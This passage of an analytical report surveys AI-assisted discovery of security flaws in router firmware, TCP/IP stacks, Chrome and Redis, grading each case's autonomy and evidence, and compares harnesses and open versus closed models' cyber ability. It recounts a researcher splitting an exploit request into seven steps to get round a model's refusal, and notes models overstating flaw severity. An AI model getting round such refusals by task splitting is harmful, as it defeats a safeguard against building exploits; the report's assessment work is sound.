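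That explanation can't apply to the fifth success. In one run, Opus 4.6 found a previously unreported command injection flaw that an attacker can exploit without logging in. It was present in every version of OpenNDS, and Forescout's staff had missed it when they reviewed the code by hand. Forescout's Rik Ferguson told Infosecurity Magazine that these were widely available models "exceeding human capability". That was true for this flaw, but Forescout's staff had found the other one first, and most of the models failed to find it even though its description was already public.

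An attacker would usually have to be nearby, because normally only people who join the Wi-Fi can reach the welcome page. The likely attacker is a guest in the café rather than someone elsewhere on the internet, so the flaw is remote in the "adjacent" sense.

The run that found the flaw qualifies as A4 because the agent worked from a single prompt on code it was given. A strict grader might choose A3, since Forescout had removed distractions from the code beforehand. Three of Opus 4.6's five runs gave a correct result, which qualifies as C1, though the sample is very small. Anyone could sign up for the model (T3), and Forescout published the result of every run (E2). The project's maintainers were working on fixes when the study came out.

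### Three more flaws, with more help

Forescout then searched the latest version of OpenNDS with RAPTOR, an open-source harness that combines Claude agents with conventional code scanners. The scanners and agents raised 72 alerts, and RAPTOR dismissed 66 of them by itself. Researchers ran a copy of OpenNDS and had another Claude agent write tests for the remaining six alerts, four of which proved false.

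The two remaining flaws were a memory overflow, which can crash the program and may allow a takeover, and a group of memory leaks. An attacker without a login can use the leaks to exhaust the device's memory within minutes. CodeQL, one of the conventional scanners, had flagged both flaws first, so the models mainly contributed by sorting and testing.

RAPTOR did not find the command injection that Opus 4.6 had found from a plain prompt. In that flaw, data passes from a C program into a shell script, and the scanners cannot trace it from one to the other. Forescout wrote additional rules and improved its prompts, and this custom workflow found a fourth flaw, another command injection involving both C and shell code. A harness can evidently limit what a model finds when its other tools determine which code the model examines.

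The 66 alerts that RAPTOR's filter dismissed probably include some real flaws. In a sample of the alerts that FirmHive dismissed, about a quarter were real, though RAPTOR's filter may be better. People prepared the running copy and wrote the extra rules, so the work that found these three flaws was at A3.

### The flaws OpenWrt confirmed

Hacker House's audit of OpenWrt has the best outside confirmation of any of these cases. The audit examined LuCI, OpenWrt's browser-based administration interface, whose source code is public. The Hacker News reports that an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 35B Heretic, produced many candidate flaws, and that Hacker House uses a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, to filter them.

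Hacker House submitted seven findings, four of which required a login. OpenWrt's maintainers tested the reports and found that one flaw Hacker House had thought needed a login could be exploited without one. The maintainers discovered two more weaknesses while preparing the fixes.

OpenWrt had already fixed two of the flaws in its development version, and it credits one of those to a different reporter, nebusecurity. Hacker House doesn't know whether its report and nebusecurity's described the same flaw.

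This is E3 evidence for the flaws but weak evidence of autonomy. Researchers confirmed every finding by hand before submitting it and sometimes had to adjust the exploit code. The process begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack and how, and it is unclear how much of it a person writes, so a rating of A2 or A3 seems right. Hacker House has not published how many candidates it rejected, so the models' precision cannot be calculated. None of the seven findings gives a stranger control of an OpenWrt router with default settings.

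CVE-2026-53921, the critical OpenWrt flaw from the same month, is not part of this case. The Hacker News describes the AI audit as separate from the release that fixed the flaw, and its account does not link the flaw's discovery to an AI system.

### Searching closed router firmware

OpenNDS and LuCI are both open source. A security researcher who writes as stigward describes a test on closed firmware from a Totolink T10 home router. Five memory flaws in the program that handles the router's web requests had recently received CVE numbers, which made the firmware a good test case for PRIZM ZERO, a search tool that stigward's team was developing.

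The team unpacked the firmware and gave the tool that one program. Analysis scripts raised 236 alerts. An agent running an unnamed language model then examined the code behind each alert and kept 99, and removing duplicates left 35. Four of the five known flaws were among those 35. The fifth did not exist in the firmware version the team had downloaded.

The team checked all 35 by hand and judged 27 to be real, a precision of 77%. At least 11 of those already had CVE numbers, so at most 16 were new.

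The share of real findings depends heavily on what counts as "real". Two of the 27 could only crash the program, and stigward marks another eight as "constrained", apparently because they depend on how the owner has configured the router. In one of those eight, the data comes from the router's own operating system and an attacker is unlikely to control it, so the agent lowered the severity from high to low. Excluding these ten findings leaves 17 of the 35, or 49%.

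Some of the agent's mistakes were crude. It declared that an attacker had full control over a value that the program always sets itself. Checking the only place that calls the function would have revealed the error. Deduplication also discarded real flaws, because it merged command injections with overflows right beside them.

The case is graded A3 because people picked and prepared the program. Its correctness grade is C1. The tool was for internal use (T1), and the team published its full output (E2). stigward writes that botnets actively target remotely exploitable flaws in Totolink's web server, but does not say which of the 27 flaws an attacker could use without logging in.

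In a broader test, researchers at Finite State, a firm that analyses firmware for manufacturers, spent six months running language models on 35 firmware images from Linux-based routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and small embedded devices. After a first round of sorting, they had 802 possible flaws that would let an attacker inject commands or code. They proved 68 of these, or 8.5%, with a reproducible test on the manufacturer's own compiled programs. Counting memory flaws as well, they demonstrated more than 140 exploits.

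This is one of the few published failure rates in the field, but some of the other 734 candidates may be real flaws that the researchers had no way to test. Some firmware will not run in emulation, and Finite State also mentions complicated trigger conditions and processor types that lack good testing tools. The figures come from a press release for a conference talk, which gives no separate number for routers and does not name the models.

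These systems' percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. FirmHive's 71% comes from examining the firmware, whereas Finite State accepted only flaws that it could trigger, a stricter test that gives a lower percentage even if the model is just as good.

The number of candidate flaws and the number of real ones both matter to the manufacturers who receive the reports. In ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns*, Forescout's Daniel dos Santos points out that manufacturers must also sort through AI-generated reports of flaws that do not exist. If a team submits 802 candidates, the manufacturer has to find the 68 real flaws among them.

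Others in the industry use AI more as an assistant. The security firm Software Secured describes an analysis of Tenda router firmware with Wairz, a tool that lets an AI agent of the user's choice help with unpacking, emulation and fuzzing while a person directs the work, which is roughly A2. Manufacturers have the advantage of their own source code. SonicWall's *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* describes how the firewall maker extracts every function from its C code for later analysis and has Claude Sonnet suggest possible flaws in each source file, such as a buffer overflow in a web management interface. A manufacturer may well fix such a flaw without announcing that a model found it.

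### Ten network stacks for about $2,000

The largest search for remote flaws with published costs examined a component, the TCP/IP stack, rather than a complete device. The stack is the software that lets a device send and receive data over a network. Small devices often use a ready-made stack, so a single flaw can affect industrial equipment, medical devices and network hardware from many manufacturers.

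Forescout searched ten of these stacks with commercially available Claude models and published the results on 12 November. Its researchers had already studied seven of them (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes the process. Code scanners flagged suspicious patterns, and AI agents judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit them. The system then tried to run the software and trigger each flaw, and researchers could step in to guide it.

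| Measure | Result | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 | |
| Candidates after removing duplicates | 312 | |
| Confirmed flaws | 99 | 66 new and 33 already known |
| Precision | about 32% | 99 of 312 |
| Recall on known flaws | about 40% | 33 of 82 |
| Model costs | $1,200 to $2,300 | including estimated costs for tests |
| Model cost per new flaw | $18 to $35 | total divided by 66 |

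Of the new flaws, 52% were of high or critical severity. Forescout reported 54 of the 66 to developers because it believed they still affected the latest versions, so the other 12 probably affect only devices with older software. Several projects have released fixes, and Siemens has identified affected building controllers.

The price is very low, but it covers only the models. Forescout's analysis took about 10 hours and its validation about 80, or about 15 minutes for each of the 312 candidates. Infosecurity Magazine describes the validation as manual, while Help Net Security says the system did some of the testing under supervision. If a researcher worked all 80 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, that would add $8,000 and bring the cost of each new flaw to between $139 and $156. Most of that would be for labour, but it is still cheap for a flaw in software that many manufacturers use.

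Infosecurity Magazine also quotes a cost of $2.58 per finding, which is the $935 spent inspecting the code divided by the 362 initial findings. Most of those findings were duplicates or did not hold up.

Forescout compares the 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis in Project Memoria, its study of 14 network stacks in 2020 and 2021. If one person did that analysis full time, it took around 1,500 hours, or about 17 times as long. But the 90 hours don't include building the new system, which was partly based on the earlier work. Researchers used records from their past investigations to create 32 scanning rules, which they reviewed and refined before the search.

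Those rules probably helped a great deal. Forescout concluded in its Project Memoria report that bugs in network stacks are "almost predictable", because different programmers keep making the same mistakes. A system that starts with a list of those mistakes has an advantage over a newcomer, who would have to compile one first. However, a capable attacker could write similar rules from published reports.

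The system found about 40% of the known flaws, but its recall on unfamiliar flaws may be lower because researchers had drawn its rules from investigations of much the same software. If it also found 40% of the unknown flaws, its 66 new ones would imply that about 100 more are still in the ten stacks. The system did best on memory errors in code that processes incoming traffic and worse on mistakes in logic or design, such as supposedly random numbers that an attacker can predict.

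This is A3 rather than A4 because people wrote the rules, prepared an environment in which each stack would run, refined the agents' instructions and could intervene during testing. Dos Santos told Infosecurity Magazine that "AI did not eliminate the need for expert vulnerability researchers". Only 32% of the candidates were confirmed, which is C0 for correctness, and a C0 system gets no credit for autonomy. The grade would be higher if it counted only the flaws that passed the system's own tests, but the published figures combine those tests with the researchers' review.

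A network stack processes traffic before any program above it can check a password, so attackers can often exploit a memory flaw in the stack without logging in. Some devices with the stack may not be vulnerable because the manufacturer switched off the affected feature. Differences between devices can also slow an attacker down. In September, according to Cybersecurity Dive, Forescout researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit for a known pre-authentication flaw from one industrial controller to another. They still saw significant hurdles to repeating the attack without human guidance.

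One of Forescout's ten investigations led to network hardware, a discontinued wireless access point. While examining its firmware, the system also found seven flaws specific to that device, including administrator passwords that the owner cannot change and an overflow in the firmware upload process. Compiled programs like this firmware cost about six times as much to inspect as source code and took about twice as long.

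### Stronger models, neighbouring targets

The models in these cases are no longer the best available. Anthropic has used an unreleased internal model on other software, with more impressive results. The company's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains, one of which takes over a Linux machine remotely without its user doing anything. In November, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reported a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that most server firmware is based on.

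Neither result is from network hardware. Many routers run Linux, but a Linux flaw affects a router only if the router uses the vulnerable part. Likewise, the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747 affects a FreeBSD-based firewall only if the firewall uses the vulnerable part. These results still make it likely that a strong model would do better on router software than Opus 4.6 did on OpenNDS, though a published test on routers would be better evidence.

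### How many were both autonomous and remote

Almost all of the evidence comes from companies that sell or are developing security products or services. They have more reason to publish successes than to report the devices on which their agents found nothing. Forescout and Finite State, to their credit, released figures that make their systems look worse. FirmAgent comes from academic researchers, who also prefer to publish what worked.

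The table leaves out the access tier and adds FirmAgent for comparison. "Remote" includes attackers who have to be on the same local network.

| Case | What people did | Remote, without a login? | Who confirmed the flaws | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSpeeder firmware, pwn.ai | Chose the target, by pwn.ai's account | Yes, from the internet | A third party's proof; no reply from XSpeeder | A4 claimed, correctness unknown, E2 |
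| OpenNDS, command injection found by Opus 4.6 | Supplied edited source code and one prompt | Yes, probably from the local network | Forescout; maintainers preparing fixes | A4, C1 on five runs, E2 |
| OpenNDS, three other flaws | Set up tests and wrote rules | Yes for the memory leaks, which only cause a crash; unclear for two | Forescout; maintainers preparing fixes | A3, too few results for correctness, E2 |
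| Totolink T10 firmware | Unpacked the image and chose the program | Remote; login requirements unclear | stigward's team; some flaws already had CVE numbers | A3, C1, E2 |
| OpenWrt's LuCI, Hacker House | Confirmed each finding before reporting it | Three of seven, under special conditions | OpenWrt | A2 or A3, correctness unknown, E3 |
| Ten TCP/IP stacks, Forescout | Wrote rules, prepared tests and guided them | Likely for many of the memory flaws | Forescout; several projects released fixes | A3, C0 before validation, E3 for some flaws |
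| 35 firmware images, Finite State | Unclear | Unclear | Finite State only | Autonomy unclear, C0 before testing, E1 |
| 14 router images, FirmAgent | Recorded sample traffic | Unclear how many | Ji and colleagues, on real devices; 17 CVE numbers | A3, C2, E2 |

Two of these flaws, the one in XSpeeder's firmware and the command injection in OpenNDS, appear to have been found autonomously by AI and to be remotely exploitable without a login. Only the XSpeeder flaw qualifies if "remote" means exploitable by anyone on the internet. No independent party has confirmed that either flaw was found autonomously. The OpenNDS case is more convincing because Forescout published its failed runs along with the successful one.

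The number across the whole industry could be higher. Lbath and colleagues graded one firmware-analysis agent A4 for discovery, but their scheme does not cover whether the flaws it found were remotely exploitable. Manufacturers' advisories would not settle the count either. OpenWrt, for example, credits Matthew Hickey and Hacker House for the LuCI findings, but the credit does not show which part of the work Qwen or Claude did.

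## What open models have found in real software, and how much the harness contributes

It remains unclear how much Qwen contributed to the OpenWrt audit, but other researchers have given open models much larger targets than a router's administration pages. Lbath and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have since reached about the same autonomy as closed ones in discovering and validating flaws. Their scheme grades a model together with its harness, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The harness's contribution affects how fast the ability spreads, because several harnesses are open source and anyone can copy them.

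### What a harness adds to a fixed model

*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes a harness as the program that determines which agents exist, how they share information, which tools each can use and how they retry after a failure. According to its abstract, changing only the harness can change the same model's success rate several-fold on public tests of agents. On firmware, FirmHive raised dozens of times as many alerts as a single agent with the same model, largely by dividing the work, but many were false.

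A written record of hypotheses helps too. An agent that starts with an empty context can read what earlier agents suspected and tested, so it doesn't repeat their failures. Tools let an agent observe instead of guess. A fuzzer, for example, needs a small test program for each part of the code it tests, which people usually had to write by hand. Bajaj and colleagues point out that agents can write these programs for an entire codebase.

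A harness also has to reject unproven claims. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, warns that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that its hedged guesses vastly outnumber its solid findings. Cloudflare saw more false alarms in C and C++, which are common in firmware. Requiring the agent to trigger a flaw before reporting it removes most of this noise, but can also exclude real flaws that are hard to trigger, such as those that depend on hardware the agent doesn't have.

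### IronCurtain

Niels Provos, a security researcher who used to work at Google, built a harness called IronCurtain and described it in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*. He wanted to know whether ordinary commercial and open models could make the kind of discoveries Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview.

An agent called the orchestrator runs each investigation without reading the target's code. It reads an append-only journal and decides which specialist agent to send next. Each specialist starts with an empty context, catches up from the journal and files on disk, and then forms or tests a hypothesis. The tests begin with a small program that exercises a single function. If that looks promising, the agents test several components together, and finally the whole system on a virtual machine.

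Provos first tried an early version of the harness on a 27-year-old flaw in the network code of the operating system OpenBSD, which Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. He had added that code, including the flaw, to OpenBSD in 1998. Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, but the harness couldn't start an OpenBSD machine, so it produced no proof. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 manually until it crashed a running copy of OpenBSD. This is weak evidence of discovery, since he chose the code knowing that the flaw was there. But the attempt showed him what the harness lacked, and he reports that the next investigations ran without manual guidance.

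Those investigations turned up previously unreported vulnerabilities and other serious bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In a media framework, Opus 4.6 found a flaw and proved it in a partial test, but needed some human guidance to trigger it in the full program. For another project, a software library, Provos replaced the Claude models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and changed nothing else. GLM 5.1 found an eighteen-year-old memory flaw and wrote a proof confirming its type. If his account is right, this is A4 for discovery by an open model, in a library that many internet-facing systems use.

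Provos, not GLM 5.1, established how dangerous the flaw was. He used Opus 4.7, which he considers stronger at such analysis. He also wanted an exploit to settle the severity, but Opus refused to write one. When he split the work into seven steps, it completed two and then refused again. An attacker with an unrestricted open model would not face these refusals, as Provos argues, but he didn't test whether an open model could have completed the other five steps.

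A run on a medium-sized codebase used about 10 million tokens and cost $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens over five runs because it needed more attempts to reach the same conclusion. It ran on the servers of Z.AI, which charges $1.40 per million tokens of new input and $0.26 for input it has recently processed, so 27 million input tokens would cost between $7 and $38. Output tokens cost more. Provos also tried a smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, but it could not run the workflow at all, so the "any model" in his title is an exaggeration.

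Outsiders cannot check the new finds yet. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), reprinted on 11 August by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, still withheld the projects' names while CVE numbers and fixes were pending. The evidence is therefore E1, although Provos is unlikely to have invented the finds, given his long record in security.

### Two confirmed flaws in Chrome

*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* presents AgentFlow, a system that designs the harness automatically. AgentFlow represents each candidate harness as a graph of agents, tools and connections, and tries it on the target. It uses signals from the running target to help identify which part of the harness failed, then rewrites that part. With Opus 4.6, AgentFlow scored 84.3% on TerminalBench-2, a public test of agents, the highest score on the leaderboard at the time.

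AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Forescout's test, the same model had raised false alarms in all five attempts on OpenNDS. The harness is an obvious explanation for the difference, but the targets also differ, and perhaps the number of attempts does too. Running Kimi K2.5 on Chrome with a plain harness would separate these causes, but the abstract includes no such result.

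The abstract gives CVE numbers for two of the ten flaws and calls both critical "sandbox-escape" vulnerabilities. Google fixed both. Its release note, which FreeBSD reproduces in its vulnerability database, rates CVE-2026-6297 as Critical and credits someone called "heapracer". Wiz's *CVE-2026-5280* credits the same person with the other flaw. However, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5280* lists Chromium's rating as only High and describes the attacker's code as running inside the sandbox, which is not an escape.

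Google has confirmed both flaws, and the claimed severity of one. It didn't mention AI in its release note, so AgentFlow's developers are the only source for Kimi K2.5's role. AgentFlow also had advantages that a firmware search often lacks. Chrome's source code is public, so AgentFlow's developers could build their own copies of the browser and add code to record what happens inside it.

### Nineteen claimed flaws in Redis, three shown

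In July 2026 Chaofan Shou, who had also worked on AgentFlow, and other researchers made a bigger claim for the newer Kimi K3. According to The Stack's *Redis ships seven security releases after Kimi PoC*, they said that agents running on Kimi K3 had taken 90 minutes to find 19 zero-days in Redis, a widely used open-source database, and another 27 minutes to turn one into a working exploit. Chaos Labs' *Open Model Offensive Cyber* adds that 32 agents worked in parallel and that Shou published exploits for four versions of Redis, but cautions that nobody had independently reproduced the results. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights, but was about to.

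Redis responded on 27 July in *Security update* (Means, 2026), which confirmed three distinct flaws in the published material. Other researchers, apparently unconnected with Shou's group, had already reported all three through Redis's reward programme. Shou's group had not sent Redis a report, and Redis had not seen a complete list or technical details of the other 16.

Redis already knew about the three flaws, so none was a zero-day. They are still decent evidence of Kimi K3's ability, because the earlier reports went privately to Redis and the model is unlikely to have learned of the flaws in training. The researchers' claims about the other 16 flaws, the 90 minutes and the absence of human help remain unconfirmed. With only three of the 19 flaws confirmed, support for the headline number is thin, though more may prove real.

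The exploits were serious enough that Redis acted quickly, shipping seven releases on 23 July. A day later, the researchers claimed they could break the newest of these, version 8.8.1. They may have been using the third flaw, since Means wrote that the July releases fixed two of the three flaws in the open-source versions and that the remaining fix would follow soon.

An attacker has to run database commands to reach the confirmed flaws, which means logging in first if the server requires a password. Redis also advises customers not to expose the database to the public internet. On a properly configured server, an attacker can therefore exploit the flaws remotely, but only after logging in.

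### The same code, 24 combinations

The Chrome and Redis results show what a model and a harness achieved together. Measuring their separate contributions requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) came closest to this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They ran 24 combinations of model and harness, twice each, on about 150 files of a program that passes requests to AI models. They call the program Conduit and withhold its real name because some of the flaws remain unfixed.

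Their harness, DeepSec, first picks out suspicious files by fixed rules. A model then investigates them and, in a separate session, reviews its own findings. A model from a different family checked each surviving finding that was new, and each also needed a proof that worked on a local copy. This process, run by the researchers and not by Conduit's developers, confirmed 265 security flaws across all the runs. None had been public, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The developers' feedback suggests that the models usually overstated how severe the flaws were.

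In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the prompts given to four models. The minimal prompt only asked for security vulnerabilities. The detailed prompt added a list of flaw types, advice on avoiding false alarms and guidance on rating severity. A further version also included a code map, made with the CodeQL scanner, showing which functions call each other and where outside data enters. GLM-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B are open-weight models. Each cell gives the average number of confirmed flaws per run, the share of reports that were false or unresolved, and the cost of a run.

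| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0; 10.0%; $100 | 86.5; 6.5%; $108 | 80.0; 5.3%; $107 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5; 18.4%; $6 | 91.5; 11.2%; $20 | 87.0; 18.3%; $5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5; 13.3%; $13 | 71.5; 28.4%; $71 | 42.0; 29.4%; $24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0; 32.3%; $0.12 | 21.0; 20.8%; $0.22 | 25.5; 32.9%; $0.25 |

The detailed prompt helped GLM-5.1 most, raising the number of flaws it found by 134%, compared with 62% for Gemma, 26% for Composer and 8% for GPT-5.5. On these figures, better instructions brought an open model most of the way to the level of a leading closed one. GLM-5.1's false reports also rose, from about 5 per run to about 28.

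GLM-5.1's 134% gain with the detailed prompt may partly come from longer effort. When the researchers tried six ways of adding information to that prompt, including the code map, GLM-5.1 found only 31.5 to 42 flaws and cost $13 to $24 a run, much closer to its results with the minimal prompt. Extra information about the code seems unlikely to undo nearly all the benefit of good instructions. The runs with the detailed prompt alone came from the study's main comparison, where GLM-5.1 evidently did far more work, at about five times the cost of the minimal prompt. Depending on the version, the harness increased the number of flaws GLM-5.1 found by anywhere from 3% to 134%.

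Galea Curmi and Wilde advise reading these figures as rough effect sizes, since a model's count could change by a third from one run to the next. Every version, including the one with the minimal prompt, ran inside DeepSec, so the experiment measures the value of better instructions and information but can't show how the models would have done without a harness.

### Ninety-four per cent precise, and most flaws missed

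DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, had the best precision of all 24 combinations. With its August version, 94.5% of the security reports that passed its own review were true, compared with 93.5% for GPT-5.5 and 84.2% for Opus 5. That precision would correspond to C2 on Lbath and colleagues' scale.

The same model found only 50 flaws per run, and its two runs together found 64 of the 265 known flaws, or 24%. GLM-5.3, with a precision of 85%, found 121 per run and 160 altogether, or about 60%. The list of 265 is itself incomplete, because the researchers' other checks found 65 confirmed defects, including ordinary bugs, that none of the main runs had reported.

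DeepSeek achieved its precision partly by rejecting unproven claims, but some of those claims described real flaws. When the August version reviewed its own work, it dropped 100 reports of ordinary bugs and security flaws, 66 of which the researchers later judged to be true. Many of the 66 were duplicates of findings it kept, but the review still removed about 23% of the real defects it had found, a larger share than most models lost. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only about 2% in the same step, with nearly the same precision.

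The April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reverse in the same harness, with 69 flaws per run and 26.3% false reports. Quoting 94.5% as the precision of DeepSeek V4 Pro without specifying the version would therefore overstate the earlier release's precision by about 20 points.

Conduit is also a poor stand-in for a router. It is written in TypeScript, which largely rules out the buffer overflows common in firmware. The largest group of flaws, 68 of the 265, were ways to bypass the program's own policies, and only 9 were in the group that covers injection.

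### Whether any model will do

Provos calls the discovery of vulnerabilities "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". GLM 5.1's find supports this view, as do two benchmarks in which models search for many real flaws. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models below the frontier searched for 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had originally discovered. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 in four passes, but all ten together found 84 in forty. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 for $66, while Luna's four passes cost $128. A harness can evidently make up for some of a model's weakness by combining it with others that miss different flaws.

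*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested models on compiled programs, which makes it closer to firmware analysis. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 distinct bugs in 12 targets for $11 each. Grok found 25 but cost about twenty times as much in total, and the researchers estimated that DeepSeek's bugs would earn more in rewards. DeepSeek was also among the three most precise of the seven models, with 79% of its reports valid.

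The same Windows benchmark has the best evidence against Provos. Its GLM model inspected 113 of the 154 functions known to contain flaws but named only 13 of them in its distinct valid reports. A harness can lead a model to the right function, but the model still has to recognize the flaw. Longer runs didn't help much either. DeepSeek's reports were all correct in the first part of its budget, 88% correct in the next and 33% correct in the last, when it found only two more bugs.

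In Galea Curmi and Wilde's main comparison, the choice of model also mattered more than the prompt. Among the models they ran through the same simple agent software, the average number of confirmed flaws per run ranged from 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 121 for GLM-5.3, a factor of more than ten. The best prompt improved a model by a factor of 2.3 at most. On a small set of 21 known flaws in C and C++ programs, GLM-5.1 found 8 without the code map and 10 with it, even though the researchers gave it the file that contained each flaw. GPT-5.5 found 14 without the map and 15 with it.

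So a good harness lowers the minimum standard a model has to meet but doesn't eliminate it. The distilled Qwen fell below that minimum, and GLM 5.1 meets it for at least some targets. That may be enough for an attacker, but a manufacturer hoping to rid its product of flaws has much more reason to care which model it uses.

Exploiting a bug is a further hurdle, and many crashes don't even lead to a reported bug. In the Windows test, Kimi recorded 129 crashes but reported only about 15 distinct bugs. The published Redis exploits are the best sign that open models can get from finding a bug to a working exploit, but nobody outside the group has confirmed how much of the work Kimi K3 did on its own.

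### Open models and router firmware

No independent party has confirmed that an open model itself found any of the documented flaws in router firmware. The closest cases each fail to meet that standard for a different reason.

OpenWrt confirmed flaws from the Hacker House audit but did not confirm Qwen's role in finding them. On OpenNDS, DeepSeek V3.2 only rediscovered a flaw that Forescout had already reported.

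FirmHive ran on an open model, but only Zhang and colleagues themselves checked its alerts. FirmAgent provides the strongest evidence that open models can find real flaws, since its model, DeepSeek-R1, is also open-weight and some of the flaws it found have CVE numbers. However, a CVE number does not require the manufacturer's agreement, as the XSpeeder case showed, and FirmAgent's fuzzer and its developers' preparation also contributed to the results.

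Most of FirmAgent's proofs worked unchanged on real devices, so the missing confirmation probably reflects a lack of checking more than a limit on what open models can do.

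## How many months open models trail closed models on cyber tasks

Nobody has independently confirmed that an open model found a router flaw by itself, so there is no confirmed date on which open models caught up with closed ones on routers. The next best evidence comes from tests in which evaluators give open and closed models the same tasks and compare when each kind reached a given level. Published estimates of the lag range from about 4 to 14 months, largely because they measure different things.

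### How to measure lag

Lag always refers to a particular test and a particular score, s, on that test:

lag(s) = date an open model first reaches s − date a closed model first reached s

If a closed model first solved half of a test's tasks in January and an open model did so in July, the lag at 50% is six months. The lag at 80% may be longer or shorter. If no open model has reached 80% yet, the lag is known only to exceed the time since a closed model reached it.

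Evaluators often start with a new open model instead, find the closed model that performs most like it, and subtract the release dates. This nearly always produces an estimate of the lag, but only for abilities that open models already have. A recent jump in closed models' abilities doesn't affect the estimate until later open models either match it or fail to.

The measured lag can differ by months depending on the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks.

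A test can also be too easy to show how far one model trails another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that on many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both models scored near the maximum. Those scores hardly reflected how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. An open model that reaches the top of such a test will seem to have caught up even if it is still far behind on harder tasks.

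The measured lag also depends on when two scores count as equal. Under a strict rule, an open model that solves 49 of 100 tasks hasn't matched a closed model that solved 50, so one unlucky task can add months to the lag. A more tolerant rule ignores any difference that could be due to chance, but on a small enough test, that makes almost any two models look equal.

### Which dates to use

The launches of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, show how the dates matter. This example assumes for now that the two models are equally good.

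Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. That day, it also started Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners the model so that they could secure important software, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It gave selected security partners access and held the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights for anyone to download. That puts the release at about 28 August.

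GLM-5.3 was announced 129 days, or 4.2 months, after Mythos Preview. The lag in partner access is the same, because both companies gave partners access at about the time of the announcement. GLM-5.3's weights were released about 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Mythos Preview was announced. The lag in public access can't be calculated for this pair, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release. The count would have to start with a later closed model that anyone could use, so it would be shorter.

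Announcement dates are reasonable for comparing two companies' technical progress. For security, the date the weights are released matters more, because from then on nobody can monitor or ban the model's users, or withdraw the model. The 143 days are roughly how long Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview before the public could download GLM-5.3.

### The AI Security Institute's estimate

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models' cyber abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the lag between open and closed models. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the most capable open model on cyber tasks at the time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

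Part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding and exploiting a flaw, breaking encryption, or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). AISI rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

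GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with older ones. When it used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched its counterparts at all four difficulty levels, although eight expert tasks are too few to conclude much from about the hardest work.

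The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. AISI gives detailed results for one of them, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

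On this range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models on cyber tasks even at release.

AISI sums up these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months for both models. This fits GLM-5.2, which was 4 months behind on the narrow tasks and almost 7 on the range. The upper figure of 7 months is too favorable to DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was 5 months behind on the narrow tasks but at least 7 on the range.

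### Whether the lag is shrinking

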